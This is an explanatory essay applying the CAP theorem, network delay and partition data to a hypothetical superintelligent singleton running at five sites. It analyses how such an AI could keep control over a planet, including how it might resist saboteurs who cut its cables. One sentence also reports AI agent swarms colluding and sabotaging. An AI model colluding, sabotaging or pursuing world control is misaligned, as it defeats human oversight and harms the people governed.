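# Consistency, availability and partition tolerance in a distributed superintelligence

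## A superintelligence that runs on many machines

A distributed system is a group of computers that work on a common task and communicate only by exchanging messages. Banks and airlines have relied on such systems for decades, and computer scientists have proved a number of theorems about what no such system can do. The best known is the CAP theorem, named after consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Roughly, when a network breaks into pieces, the machines cannot all keep answering requests and also guarantee the answers a single machine would give. A superintelligence that governed a planet would very likely be a distributed system too, and the theorems would then limit how far its parts could agree on what has happened and what to do next. Few authors have addressed this case directly, and much of what connects computer scientists' work on the theorems to philosophers' work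 on very powerful AI is inference.

### Superintelligence and the singleton

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. His definition doesn't specify the hardware, and he names an ensemble of networked computers as one possibility. A company does not qualify, even if it does things that no single person could. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that companies and scientific communities are not integrated enough to count as intellects. A group of machines therefore has to be fairly closely integrated to count as one superintelligence, though Bostrom doesn't say how closely.

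Great ability is different from supreme power. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In Bostrom's account, this agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, internal or external, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Internal threats matter a good deal for an AI that runs on many machines. If its parts could come to work against one another, the AI would have to deal with that threat over the same network that had let them diverge.

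A singleton can consist of many machines or many minds. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a civilisation whose members have all converged on the same values, and one in which a single self-enforcing moral code has spread everywhere. He writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of agents who pursue their own goals, as the citizens of a liberal democracy do. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. Agents within a singleton can therefore disagree about many things, so long as there is one agency at the top. It is harder to say whether an AI still has such an agency when its network has split, because that depends on how the split affects it.

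### Why one AI would be in many places

The singleton discussed here is a superintelligent AI that runs as many copies of the same program. Bostrom points out that once an artificial mind exists, making another costs almost nothing beyond the hardware, although he allows that it might be more efficient to put all the computing power into a single super-intellect. Even that super-intellect would probably have to run on many machines, since today's AI systems are already too large for one.

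*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 AI agents, all running the same model from Anthropic, that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. A single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, with memory, disk or processing power running out in more than half of the runs of that size. So the researchers gave each agent its own virtual machine and connected them all to one database, where the agents claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. The database mattered because agents in an earlier project on the same theorem had lost track of where the work stood, which made the first attempts fail.

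Cloud companies also spread single models across continents. *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), an AWS announcement, describes a service that can send a request for one Claude model to any supported commercial region in the world. The regions need little agreement with each other, because one customer's question rarely affects another's. A singleton's regions would need more, because money it spends in Ireland is no longer available to spend in Sydney.

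A planetary AI could in principle keep one central database, as the thousand agents did, and have every machine on Earth consult it before acting, but keeping copies in many places has advantages. *Optimistic replication*, Saito and Shapiro's survey of methods for keeping copies of data, notes that nearby copies spare users the delay of reaching across a network and that work can continue when some copies are out of reach. An AI that depends on one building also gives its enemies an obvious target, which is hard to reconcile with the power to prevent any threat to its existence.

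### Sites, replicas and updates

A site is one location where part of the AI runs. It may be a data centre with many thousands of machines, but the links within a building are short and fairly dependable, so treating it as one point in the network loses little accuracy. A replica is a site's copy of particular data or of the entire AI. A site's state is everything it has stored at a given moment, including beliefs, plans, promises and account balances. A message is anything one site sends to another, and an update is a change to the state, such as a new observation or a payment.

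Suppose the AI buys a shipment of steel through its site in São Paulo. The site records the purchase in its own replica and keeps a log entry so that it can send the update to the other sites. Each of them changes its replica when the message arrives. Until then, the other sites have a stale state, one that lacks an update already made elsewhere. If Sydney also makes a purchase before either site's message reaches the other, each site has an update that the other lacks, and their states are divergent. A stale state is corrected once the message arrives, but divergence can be harder to resolve because the combined effect of the two updates has to be worked out, and they may be impossible to combine.

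Matching replicas are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for correctness, which depends on whether the whole history of operations makes sense. *Consistency in a Partitioned Network* (Davidson, Garcia-Molina and Skeen, 1984) gives the example of a bank that keeps a copy of a customer's account at two sites. The account holds $100. The link between the sites fails, and the customer withdraws $100 at one site, then $25 and $75 at the other. Both copies now show a balance of zero, but the bank has paid out $200. If the customer had made only the first withdrawal, the copies would differ, but nothing would be wrong provided the system could recognise which was newer.

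### Four things the AI stores

Whether the parts of an AI agree depends on what they are supposed to agree about, because four kinds of content behave quite differently when messages fail to arrive.

The AI's final goal is what it pursues as an end in itself. If the designers fixed this goal permanently and gave every site the same copy, no site can miss an update, because there are none. Barring errors and tampering, the sites could be out of contact for a century and still store the same goal. If the AI can revise its goal, because it learns more about what its makers wanted or because it reflects on ethics, the goal can be out of date at one site and current at another, like any other data that changes.

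The superintelligence's picture of the world consists of its observations and the beliefs it draws from them. Every site's copy will always be somewhat out of date, but this is mostly tolerable, just as people can manage with day-old news. When two sites have seen different things, they can often just pool their observations later, because reports of separate events, such as a storm in Brazil and a strike in Singapore, can both be true.

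Plans and commitments are harder to reconcile. Davidson and her co-authors give the example of a reservation system that splits in two when a flight has one seat left. Each half sells the seat, and each sale is reasonable given what that half knows. Pooling their information afterwards can't seat both passengers, so the airline has to break its promise to one of them.

Accounts of limited resources record how much the AI has, and how much it has used, of things like money, fuel, electricity and launch slots. The bank's $100 is an example. Each site can stay within the limit by its own records while the sites together exceed it, and the excess may be used before anyone adds up the figures. Davidson and colleagues remark that a bank may be unable to reverse a transaction that has given a customer a million dollars.

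The categories overlap somewhat (a promise to deliver fuel is both a commitment and a claim on a resource). But without them, it is easy to see two parts of an AI acting at cross purposes and wrongly conclude that they have different goals. For example, one site might close a port after receiving a report of an epidemic there, while another site, which has not yet received the report, sends ten ships to the same port. An onlooker might take the sites for two agents with opposed aims, although they differ only in the information they have.

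### Five sites and a broken link

In this example, the AI runs at five sites, in Virginia, Ireland, São Paulo, Singapore and Sydney. Each runs the same program with the same final goal. These locations are realistic, since AWS lists Northern Virginia, Ireland, São Paulo and Sydney among its cloud regions, and its *Regional availability by models* includes Singapore. Normally, every site sends its updates to the other four.

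Then a failure cuts Singapore and Sydney off from the rest. Those two can still reach each other, and Virginia, Ireland and São Paulo can still reach one another, but no messages pass between the two groups. This is called a partition. All five sites still have power and keep working. On both sides, people keep asking the AI for things, and events that need a response keep happening.

The sites cannot determine with certainty that the network has split. Davidson and colleagues explain that a machine can at best identify the other machines in its own group. It cannot determine whether machines outside the group have stopped or are running but unreachable, and slow replies can make a network appear to have split when it has not. The Sydney site would receive no reply from Virginia whether the cable between them had broken or the Virginia site had been destroyed.

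Suppose the partition lasts a day. A crop disease breaks out in Brazil, and São Paulo passes the news to Virginia and Ireland. Singapore and Sydney continue to plan food shipments without knowing about the outbreak. Ireland promises the only idle salvage ship in the Indian Ocean to a port in Kenya, while Singapore promises it to one in Indonesia. The AI also has a reserve fund of $100 million, which every site may draw on. The western group spends $70 million of it and the eastern group spends $60 million. The western books show $30 million left and the eastern books show $40 million, but the AI has spent $30 million more than the fund held. The final goal stored at each of the five sites does not change during the partition.

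The simplest solution would be for one group to stop and wait. Davidson and colleagues note that this is a poor option in military command and control, where an enemy attack may have caused the partition and nobody wants the system to halt during an attack. The problem is worse for a singleton, because anyone who wanted to be free of it for a day could make half of it stop by cutting a cable.

Must the parts of such an AI act on stale or divergent states, or could a better design avoid this? If they must, do their goals also diverge, so that one agent becomes two?

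Work on copied minds gives some reason to worry about the copies' goals, and some reason not to. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) assumes that software copies of human brains diverge as each has its own experiences. But he argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies that are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group and that coordinate better than human organisations do. On this account, copies can differ in knowledge and memory and still cooperate. However, Shulman considers minds with human motives under competition, and copies of an AI with a designed goal and no rivals might cooperate better or worse.

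### From databases to minds

The theorems are about stored data and the programs that read and write it. They don't cover beliefs or goals, so applying them to an AI requires an argument.

Several recent papers draw the connection for present-day systems, some more strictly than others. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a tension in teams of AI agents between sharing an understanding of the facts and responding quickly, and compares it to the tension in the CAP theorem, but only as an analogy. In the position paper *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026), Yu, Ni and colleagues consider the consistency of memory across agents the most pressing open challenge in their area.

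*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for treating a team of AI agents as a distributed system. It argues that such a team shares four properties with a network of computers. Each agent sees only its own local context, the agents learn about one another through messages, they work at the same time, and any of them can fail. The paper also acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Agents communicate in natural language, which is ambiguous, and they tend to fail by being subtly wrong, whereas standard models of distributed systems assume well-defined failures such as a crash.

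They also ran experiments with up to five agents on programming jobs of twenty subtasks each. When the agents had to divide the work among themselves, they edited the same file at the same time, overwrote what teammates had finished, and began subtasks whose prerequisites did not exist yet. The median number of failed tests was 19, against 4 when the researchers assigned the subtasks beforehand. Every agent in a team ran the same model and had the same job, so a shared program and objective were not enough to prevent these conflicts. It is less clear what this implies for a superintelligence. The links between these agents worked, but the agents lacked a good method for dividing the work, which a more capable AI could presumably devise. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports worse behaviour among swarms of agents running its Claude models, including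 collusion and sabotage, but this too is a finding about current models.

The theorems are a different sort of evidence because they cover every program the sites could run, however capable, including ones nobody has thought of. They bear on an AI only if two premises hold. The first is that each site learns what the others have done only through messages, which is hard to deny for machines on different continents. The second is that the AI needs the guarantee that the theorem rules out, which depends on the information involved. The AI seems to need something close to that guarantee to manage a reserve fund with a hard limit. It mostly does not need it for its picture of the world, since beliefs come in degrees and an hour-old belief is often good enough.

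The AI might also be able to use predictions in place of messages. Sydney runs the same program as Virginia, so it could simulate what Virginia would do, perhaps with great accuracy. A prediction doesn't provide the guarantees that the theorems are about, but a sufficiently good one may be all the AI needs in practice. The prediction will be good when Virginia is acting on facts that both sites had before the link broke, but much weaker when Virginia is responding to newer events, such as something that happened an hour ago in Brazil.

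## Communication delay and broken links on a planetary scale

Sites that depend on messages have two problems, delay and partition. Delay is the time between one site sending a message and another receiving it, and physics sets a minimum for it. Partitions come from faults, mistakes and attacks, so a clever enough AI could presumably make them rarer.

### The minimum delay

No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart along the surface, half the planet's circumference. Light in a vacuum covers that distance in about 67 milliseconds. It travels through glass at roughly two-thirds of that speed, so an optical fibre of the same length takes about 100 milliseconds. Real cables take longer because they bend around coastlines and pass through equipment that adds delay. Even a signal sent straight through the centre of the planet, perhaps as a beam of neutrinos, would need about 42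 milliseconds.

People barely notice a wait of 67 milliseconds, but a faster mind could do a lot of thinking in that time. The subjective delay is the actual delay multiplied by how many times faster than a human the AI thinks. "Subjective" here refers to how much thinking fits into the wait, and doesn't imply that the AI experiences anything. For a mind running a million times faster than a human, 67 milliseconds becomes 67,000 seconds, or about 18.6 hours.

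| Route | One-way delay | At 1,000 times human speed | At 1,000,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m of fibre in one building | 0.5 microseconds | 0.5 milliseconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Halfway round the Earth, vacuum | 67 milliseconds | 67 seconds | 18.6 hours |
| Halfway round the Earth, fibre | 100 milliseconds | 100 seconds | 28 hours |
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 21 minutes | 15 days |
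| Earth to Mars at its closest | 3 minutes | 2 days | 6 years |
| Earth to Mars at its farthest | 22 minutes | 15 days | 42 years |

Bostrom makes a similar calculation in *Superintelligence* (2014). Light is about a million times faster than a jet, so to a mind sped up a million times, sending a message across the world would feel about as slow as flying that distance feels to a human. He expects very fast minds that need to talk often to move close together, perhaps into the same building.

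### Is a million-fold speed-up realistic?

The estimate that an AI could think a million times faster than a person comes from comparing components. A neuron takes about a millisecond to complete a cycle, and a computer chip takes about a nanosecond. But an AI may need a great many chip cycles for each step of its reasoning, and nobody has shown that today's models think anywhere near a million times faster than people. As a crude measure, they write text perhaps tens or hundreds of times faster than a person speaks. A message takes about 0.1 seconds to travel halfway round the world by fibre, which would be 10 seconds of subjective time at 100 times human speed and about 28 hours at a million times.

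Speed of thought is also easily confused with throughput, the total work done per hour. The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours did more than three years of work between them, but each had at most 28.7 hours to think. Adding agents does not lengthen the wait each one experiences.

Throughput does affect how stale other sites' information becomes, though. A site that makes a million decisions a second will have made 100,000 of them before news of the first gets halfway round the world by fibre, even if each decision comes from a slow thinker.

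How much a delay matters also depends on what the message is about. A ship in the Indian Ocean moves less than a metre in 67 milliseconds, so a report of its position is still accurate when it arrives, however fast the AI thinks. But a report of Virginia's plans may be out of date, because if Virginia thinks a million times faster than a human, it has had 18.6 subjective hours to change them since it sent the message. A very fast AI could therefore have excellent information about the outside world while its information about itself is badly outdated.

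### Sandberg on very large computers

The fullest physical analysis of minds spread over large distances is by Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a review of the limits on computers as large as planets. He measures the effect of delay with a ratio:

S = length / (signal speed × time for one processing step)

S is roughly the number of steps that one part of the system completes while it waits for a signal from another part. For the human brain, Sandberg assumes a length of 10 cm, signals at 100 metres per second and a step of one millisecond, which gives an S of about 1. His figure for the Internet is about 3, which looks surprisingly low because he assumes a length of only 1,000 km and apparently a step of about a millisecond. With 20,000 km of fibre and a step of one nanosecond, S is 100 million.

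Delay is much less restrictive if a step is a whole act of thought instead of a single operation. Sandberg notes that the human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds. He concludes that a human-like mind in software, running at normal speed, could extend up to 30,000 km before delays began to slow it down. The Earth fits within that limit, but only tightly if signals travel through fibre instead of a vacuum, which reduces the limit to about 20,000 km. The limit also shrinks in proportion to the speed-up. In a vacuum, it is 30 km at 1,000 times human speed, about the size of a city, and 30 metres at a million times, which agrees with Bostrom's guess about minds sharing a building.

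A larger mind could slow down until its parts can keep in step. Sandberg's blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates that a system with a radius of 6,000 km, slightly smaller than the Earth, could keep all its parts in step at about 25 cycles per second. If each part also has to wait for an answer, the rate halves. (The same delays limit how often distant sites can make a joint decision.)

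Sandberg's other solution is a hierarchy of small subsystems that stay synchronized internally, run at full speed, and exchange messages with one another on slower timescales. He models it on the human brain, in which low-level systems handle most perception and movement quickly, and slower, higher-level systems regulate them when needed. He conjectures that a hierarchy with more levels could support much larger minds that are still unified at the top.

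In the five-site example, each site would run at full speed and handle local matters itself. Singapore and Sydney, about 6,300 km apart, could consult each other roughly every 60 milliseconds, and all five sites together would settle broader policy more slowly still. This seems a sensible design, and large human organisations work in much the same way, but the top level would always be working from reports that may already be out of date. The brain is also rather weak evidence that such a mind would stay unified, since its parts share one body and are never more than a fraction of a second apart. The hierarchy helps with delay but not with broken links, because a site that loses its link also loses contact with the level above it.

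### Slow links and dead ones

The speed of light sets a minimum delay for messages but no maximum. When a site in Sydney gets no reply from one in Virginia, it can't tell whether the reply is held up in an overloaded router, a cable has been cut, or the Virginia site has been destroyed.

Engineers usually deal with this by setting a timeout, a period after which a machine treats another that hasn't replied as failed. A short timeout will sometimes cut off a machine that is only slow, while a long one wastes time waiting for machines that have failed. Without a guaranteed maximum delay, no setting avoids both errors. Hazelcast's *Network Partitioning*, part of the documentation for a data storage system, points out that a program that pauses for long enough can split a group of machines even if every cable is intact. Each side then treats the other as failed and continues independently.

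These mistakes can do more damage than the original fault. *The network is reliable*, aphyr and Bailis's survey of real partitions up to about 2013, describes an incident at GitHub, a service that stores programmers' code. Trouble during maintenance on a network switch blocked traffic for 90 seconds. GitHub kept its files on pairs of servers, with one ready to take over from the other, and in some pairs each server treated its partner as dead. Each sent the other an order to shut down, a precaution against both acting as the main copy. The partition delayed the orders until the network recovered, and then both servers shut down. Restoring the pairs took five hours.

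A longer timeout might have prevented this, but a fast mind has reason to want short ones. At a million times human speed, waiting one second before giving up on a partner uses up the equivalent of more than 11 days of human thinking time. Shorter timeouts would reduce that wait but cause more false alarms.

Partitions can also be messier than a clean split into two groups. In *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems*, Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues (2018) examined 136 failures in 25 widely used systems, and 29% of them involved a partial partition, in which two groups of machines lose contact with each other while a third can still reach both. If Virginia lost its link to Sydney but Singapore could still reach both, machines in Virginia might treat Sydney as failed while Singapore was still exchanging messages with it. Traffic can also fail in one direction only.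 aphyr and Bailis describe a faulty network card that discarded incoming messages but sent outgoing ones. The machine could do no work, but its backup kept receiving its messages and so never took over, and the service was down for five hours.

### How often networks split

Studies that Alquraan and colleagues cite found network partitions as often as once a week, with repairs taking from tens of minutes to hours. Many of these partitions happened inside a single data centre, where one failed switch can isolate a rack of machines. These partitions matter less here, because each site in this example is a whole data centre. But one of the studies found a partition almost every four days in a wide-area network that spans California.

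Of the 136 failures, 80% were catastrophic by the researchers' definition, which means that the system crashed or broke one of its guarantees, for instance by losing data. In 21% of cases the system stayed in a faulty state after the network had recovered. The failures show that experienced engineers, working on systems that were supposed to tolerate partitions, often made mistakes in handling them. The figures don't measure how often a partition causes harm, because the researchers started from reports of harm and left out the minor ones.

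A clear partition occurred on 23 July 2026, when Microsoft's West US cloud region lost contact with the outside world for about five hours. Cooter (2026), in *Microsoft’s Californian outage*, reports that services running entirely within the region were unaffected, while traffic entering or leaving it was disrupted. The database company MongoDB reported on its status page, *Cluster connectivity issues in Azure westus* (2026), that some of its machines there were "appearing down". The region had also had a wide-area network fault on 10 July 2025, which lasted five and a half hours (Microsoft Azure, 2025).

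Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) discusses Microsoft's review of the outage, which was caused by a repair. Engineers set out to fix one optical device, but a software defect extended the job to every such device carrying traffic out of a data centre. A safety check was supposed to confirm that one of two redundant paths would stay open, but it assessed each device separately and approved removing them all. The physical links still looked healthy afterwards, which hid the cause from the engineers. The automatic recovery system couldn't undo the change because it needed the connection that the change had broken.

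Mistakes like this are more typical than severed cables. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), a collection of data on service failures, attributes most cloud failures to configuration errors, followed by overloads and network problems. Configuration errors cause an even larger share of the outages that affect several regions. In February 2026 the network company Cloudflare had a six-hour outage because a cleanup job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every route of a certain type. The job withdrew about 1,100 routes before engineers stopped it, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026).

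Overload can also cut off a machine. On 30 September 2026, a surge of updates overwhelmed the service that supplies Microsoft's network gateways with their settings, and some gateways that had restarted could not get theirs. Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026) records that after about 30 minutes of failed attempts, these gateways loaded the last working settings they had stored locally, and their connections came back. Using settings that might have been out of date worked because network settings change slowly and old ones are usually still right. Acting on old records of a shared reserve fund would have been much riskier.

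Damage to undersea cables often adds delay without causing a partition. Dunya News' *Submarine cable fault disrupts internet connectivity in Pakistan* (2026) reports that when a fault in the SMW5 cable slowed the country's internet in November 2026, the authorities moved traffic to other links. *EnergyNet Explained* (2025) reports that after two Baltic cables failed in November 2024, monitoring found no significant loss of data, and 20% to 30% of paths became slightly slower. Cable damage is more disruptive in places with few alternative links. Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption* reports that damage to a single cable between Syria and Egypt severely disrupted internet service across Syria, and that the state operator blamed sabotage.

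### Could a superintelligence prevent partitions?

Building more routes can make a total loss of connection between two sites very rare. Suppose each route between Singapore and Virginia is out of service 1% of the time, or nearly four days a year. If four such routes fail independently, all four will be down together for only about a third of a second a year.

But that calculation holds only if the failures are independent. If a single cause takes down all four routes for an hour each year, the sites will be cut off for that hour, and a fifth route with the same weakness won't help.

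Today's routes share more weaknesses than they appear to. Sahoo and Acharya (2026), in *Disjoint in Name Only*, examined 68 undersea cable systems in twelve intercontinental corridors. Depending on the corridor, 31% to 100% of cable pairs had landing points within 25 km of each other, close enough for one local event to threaten both. The same 25 km rule identified ten of the eleven cable pairs known to have been damaged together in 2024. A company that buys a backup from a different provider may therefore get a second path through the same stretch of coast, and it usually can't check because providers keep their maps private.

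A singleton could do better than this. It could demand every map, lay its own cables far apart and add satellites and radio links. It could probably also write far more reliable software than Microsoft's, perhaps with proofs that the software meets its specification. But a proof only covers the cases that the specification describes, and the designers of the Azure safety check had never planned for a request covering a whole data centre. If every site ran the same program, a bug that cut off one site could also cut off all the others on the same day. A superintelligence might foresee far more of these problems than human engineers do, and accidental partitions might then become very rare, but it's hard to see how it could be sure that they would never happen.

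Deliberate attack is a harder problem because an attacker chooses which links fail and when, so the favourable arithmetic no longer applies. Wu and Neumueller (2026), in *Bitcoin Under Stress*, simulated cable failures in the computer network behind the digital currency Bitcoin. When cables failed at random, 72% to 92% of the undersea links between countries had to fail before more than a tenth of the computers lost contact. An attacker who chose the most important cables needed to cut only 20%. The model treats each country as a single point and never removes links over land, so the exact numbers shouldn't be given much weight, but the gap between accident and attack is large. The five-site AI might be more exposed than Bitcoin, which has thousands of computers in about 90 countries, because an attacker could isolate the Sydney site by cutting only the links that serve it.

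Such attacks are already a practical concern. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, Haranas reports. That spring, Britain, Norway and the United States disrupted a covert Russian deep-sea exercise off Norway, according to *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026). Repairing an undersea cable typically takes 5 to 14 days, according to figures Wu and Neumueller use. A singleton can by definition prevent any threat to its supremacy, so it would presumably catch most saboteurs and repair cables faster than anyone can now. But a group far too weak to overthrow it might still cut off one site for a few hours.

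Extra routes do not reduce the minimum delay, and the spare route is often longer. While an update is in transit, the receiving site is in much the same position as in a very short partition, because it lacks the update and cannot yet get it. Even with perfect links, an AI with sites on opposite sides of the Earth would have stale state for at least 67 milliseconds after every update, unless its signals went through the planet.

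## Consistency and availability, and why a partition forces a choice

A site that lacks the latest update can answer a question anyway and risk being wrong, or it can wait until the update arrives. Designers of replicated databases already knew about this choice in the 1970s. The CAP theorem, which began as an informal principle in 1998, expresses it mathematically. *Towards Robust Distributed Systems* (Brewer, 2000), the conference talk that led to the theorem's proof, stated that a system that shares data can have at most two of consistency, availability and tolerance to network partitions. Eric Brewer, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the search company Inktomi, recalled in a 2012 article on the technology site InfoQ that revenue goals and contracts had regularly led his team to choose availability and accept weaker consistency.

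Two years after the talk, Gilbert and Lynch defined the terms exactly in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* and proved that no design can guarantee both consistency and availability on a network that may lose messages. Their definitions are narrower than the everyday meanings of the words.

### What the two words mean in the theorem

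Consistency here means linearizability. In Gilbert and Lynch's definition, there must be a single order of all operations in which each one looks as if it happened at a single instant. To its users, the system behaves as if one machine held the only copy of the data and handled requests one at a time. A read that begins after a write has finished must therefore return the value written or a later one. If the read and the write overlap, the read may return either the old value or the new one.

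Kleppmann (2015), in *Please stop calling databases CP or AP*, illustrates this with two people in a room checking their phones for the result of a football final. Alice sees the final score and tells Bob. Bob then reloads the page, reaches a lagging replica, and sees that the match is still going on. Different results would not have been surprising if they had both reloaded at the same moment. But Bob reloaded after Alice had her answer, so the system is not linearizable. The database had no record of their conversation, and a designer can't know how users talk to one another outside the system. Users of a planetary AI would have many such channels. A minister in Jakarta could phone a colleague in Dublin and find that the AI had told them different things.

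In the CAP theorem, availability means that every request to a working site eventually gets an answer that is not an error, even if that site has lost contact with all the others. The definition sets no deadline. Engineers usually use the word to mean the share of requests that a service answers successfully and in good time. A service can do very well by that measure without meeting the theorem's definition.

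"Consistency" has other meanings that matter for an AI. In logic, it means freedom from contradiction. Singapore's beliefs could be free of contradictions and still be a day out of date. They could also be false, because if a faulty sensor leads Virginia to record the wrong figure, a linearizable system will return that figure everywhere. Database designers also use the word for integrity, meaning that each transaction preserves the database's rules, such as that no two customers share an account number. A linearizable system can still break such a rule if its program never checks it.

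The third meaning is goal coherence, in which all the parts of the AI pursue the same final goal without working against one another over it. Neither goal coherence nor linearizability implies the other. For example, two rival traders can use the same linearizable order book, and two sites with identical goals can have different figures for the same account. So proving that the sites can't always be linearizable doesn't prove that their goals will diverge.

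### The proof on five sites

Suppose the AI keeps a record of whether ships may load Brazilian soybeans. Each of the five sites has a copy that reads "allowed". Then the link fails, cutting Singapore and Sydney off from the other three sites. Gilbert and Lynch prove by contradiction that no design can be both linearizable and available in this situation.

1. News of the crop disease reaches Virginia, which receives a request to change the record to "banned". Availability requires Virginia to complete the request, although it can't reach Singapore. It records the ban and confirms it.
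2. After that confirmation, a shipping agent asks Singapore whether ships may load soybeans. Availability requires Singapore to answer.
3. Now consider a second history, in which there is no disease and Virginia never receives the request. The agent asks Singapore the same question. The only correct answer is "allowed", because nobody has ever recorded anything else.
4. Singapore has the same program, the same stored data and the same messages in both histories, since nothing crosses the broken link. It must therefore give the same answer in both, which is "allowed".
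5. In the first history, that answer is wrong. The agent asked after Virginia had finished recording the ban, so a linearizable system would have returned "banned". No design can therefore have both properties.

Random choices don't help. If Singapore's program chooses its answer at random, the odds of each answer are the same in both histories, so it can't guarantee a correct answer in both.

The designers of the AI can escape the contradiction by giving up one of the guarantees. Singapore could withhold its response until the link returns. Virginia could instead wait to confirm the ban until every other site has acknowledged it, in which case Virginia is the site that fails to respond. Or both sites could answer, and the agent in Singapore might load a banned cargo. The proof doesn't depend on the relative size of the two groups, so it also holds if one site has lost contact with the other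 four.

Giving every site an accurate timer doesn't remove the choice. Gilbert and Lynch prove this in a second theorem, which also assumes that messages either arrive within a known time or not at all. If Singapore hasn't heard from Virginia for an unusually long time, the timer can show that messages are missing, but not what was in them.

### When messages are late but not lost

If there is no limit on how long a message can take, a system that answers every request during a partition cannot guarantee linearizability even when the network is not partitioned.

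An available site must answer eventually even if the link is dead, so at some point it must stop waiting. Suppose that Singapore's program waits ten minutes for a message and then answers from its own copy. Suppose also that the link works, but heavy traffic delays Virginia's message about the ban by eleven minutes. Singapore receives nothing for ten minutes, just as it would if the link were dead, so it answers "allowed". The message arrives a minute later, so Singapore has given a stale answer even though the network delivered everything. A longer wait doesn't solve the problem, because a message can always take longer still.

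A guaranteed maximum delay would let a site tell a lost message from a slow one. Gilbert and Lynch describe a design in which one central site keeps the authoritative value and the others forward their requests to it. If a message takes at most 200 milliseconds and the central site handles it within 10, a reply takes at most 410 milliseconds. If none has arrived by then, the network has lost a message. This system is linearizable whenever messages get through and returns stale data only when some have been lost.

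If a superintelligence built a network with a dependable maximum delay, its sites would no longer give stale answers merely because traffic was heavy. They would still have to choose between consistency and availability whenever a link failed.

### Why "pick two of three" is misleading

Brewer's slides gave examples of systems with each pair of properties. Single-site databases give up partition tolerance, systems that rely on majorities give up availability, and web caches give up consistency. Many engineers took this to mean that a designer can choose any two of the three.

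But partitions happen whether or not the designer has chosen to tolerate them. Kleppmann (2015) explains in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* that consistency and availability are properties of a design, while partition tolerance is an assumption about the network. If designers assume there will be no partitions and one occurs, the system may delete data or remain unresponsive even after the network recovers. Brewer also came to regard the slogan as misleading. He wrote on InfoQ that a designer who gives up partition tolerance must still give up consistency or availability once a partition occurs. He thought giving it up makes sense only if the designer expects a partition to be far less likely than other disasters, such as several simultaneous faults. A singleton might reasonably make that assumption about the machines in one building, but it would be riskier to make it about a planet on which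 some people want to cut the cables.

The choice also isn't permanent, though the slogan suggests it is. A system with working links can be both consistent and available, and when the links fail, different parts of it can choose differently. Gilbert and Lynch's *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* gives the example of an online shop, which can keep its shopping carts highly available and tolerate an occasional lost update, but needs strict consistency for billing. The right choice can change over time for the same data. An airline can sell seats on an almost empty plane from somewhat outdated records, because a few bookings missing from them will still fit, but it needs more accurate data as the plane fills up.

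In Brewer's account, a site chooses between consistency and availability whenever a timeout expires during an operation. It can cancel the operation, which reduces availability, or go ahead and risk inconsistency. Retrying only postpones the decision, and retrying forever amounts to choosing consistency. One site may therefore detect a partition while another doesn't, because the first has timed out and the second hasn't yet needed to send anything.

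The choice also arises only for data that both sides need. If the berth schedule for Singapore's port exists only in Singapore, and only local planners use it, a broken link to Virginia doesn't affect it. Gilbert and Lynch suggest organising large systems as geographical hierarchies, in which the theorem restricts the lower levels less because the machines there are closer together and better connected. Sandberg's design for very large minds uses the same kind of hierarchy. A singleton built this way could manage most local business during a partition and would face the choice mainly over matters that concern the whole planet.

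### Safety, liveness and the critics

Gilbert and Lynch see the theorem as one example of a conflict that runs through the whole study of distributed systems, between safety and liveness. A safety property is a guarantee that nothing bad ever happens. Linearizability is one, the bad event being a wrong answer. A liveness property is a guarantee that something good eventually happens, and availability is one because every request eventually gets an answer. A site that never answers anything is perfectly safe in this sense, and a site that instantly answers every question with "allowed" is perfectly live. It is hard to have both when the network or the machines are unreliable. (This technical sense of safety is much narrower than the one in "AI safety". An AI that carried out a terrible plan with flawless record-keeping would satisfy it.)

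A single wrong answer breaks a safety guarantee, but no amount of waiting can break a liveness guarantee, because the answer might still come. Kleppmann bases his most technical criticism on this difference. Because the theorem's availability has no deadline, a site that waits a week for engineers to repair the cable and then answers correctly counts as available. If every partition eventually ends, a linearizable system can meet the definition by waiting. Gilbert and Lynch's first theorem therefore holds only if partitions can last forever, which Kleppmann considers a poor model of most real networks.

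He also points out that the definition exempts failed sites, so a design could shut down every site in the smaller group and still count as available.

These objections are correct, but the theorem is easy to repair for present purposes. Suppose that every site has to answer within an hour and may not shut itself down to avoid answering. If the partition lasts a day, Virginia has time to record the ban and Singapore has time to answer the agent before any message gets through. The rest of the proof is unchanged. An AI that runs ports and power grids has deadlines for nearly everything it does, so the version with a deadline is the relevant one.

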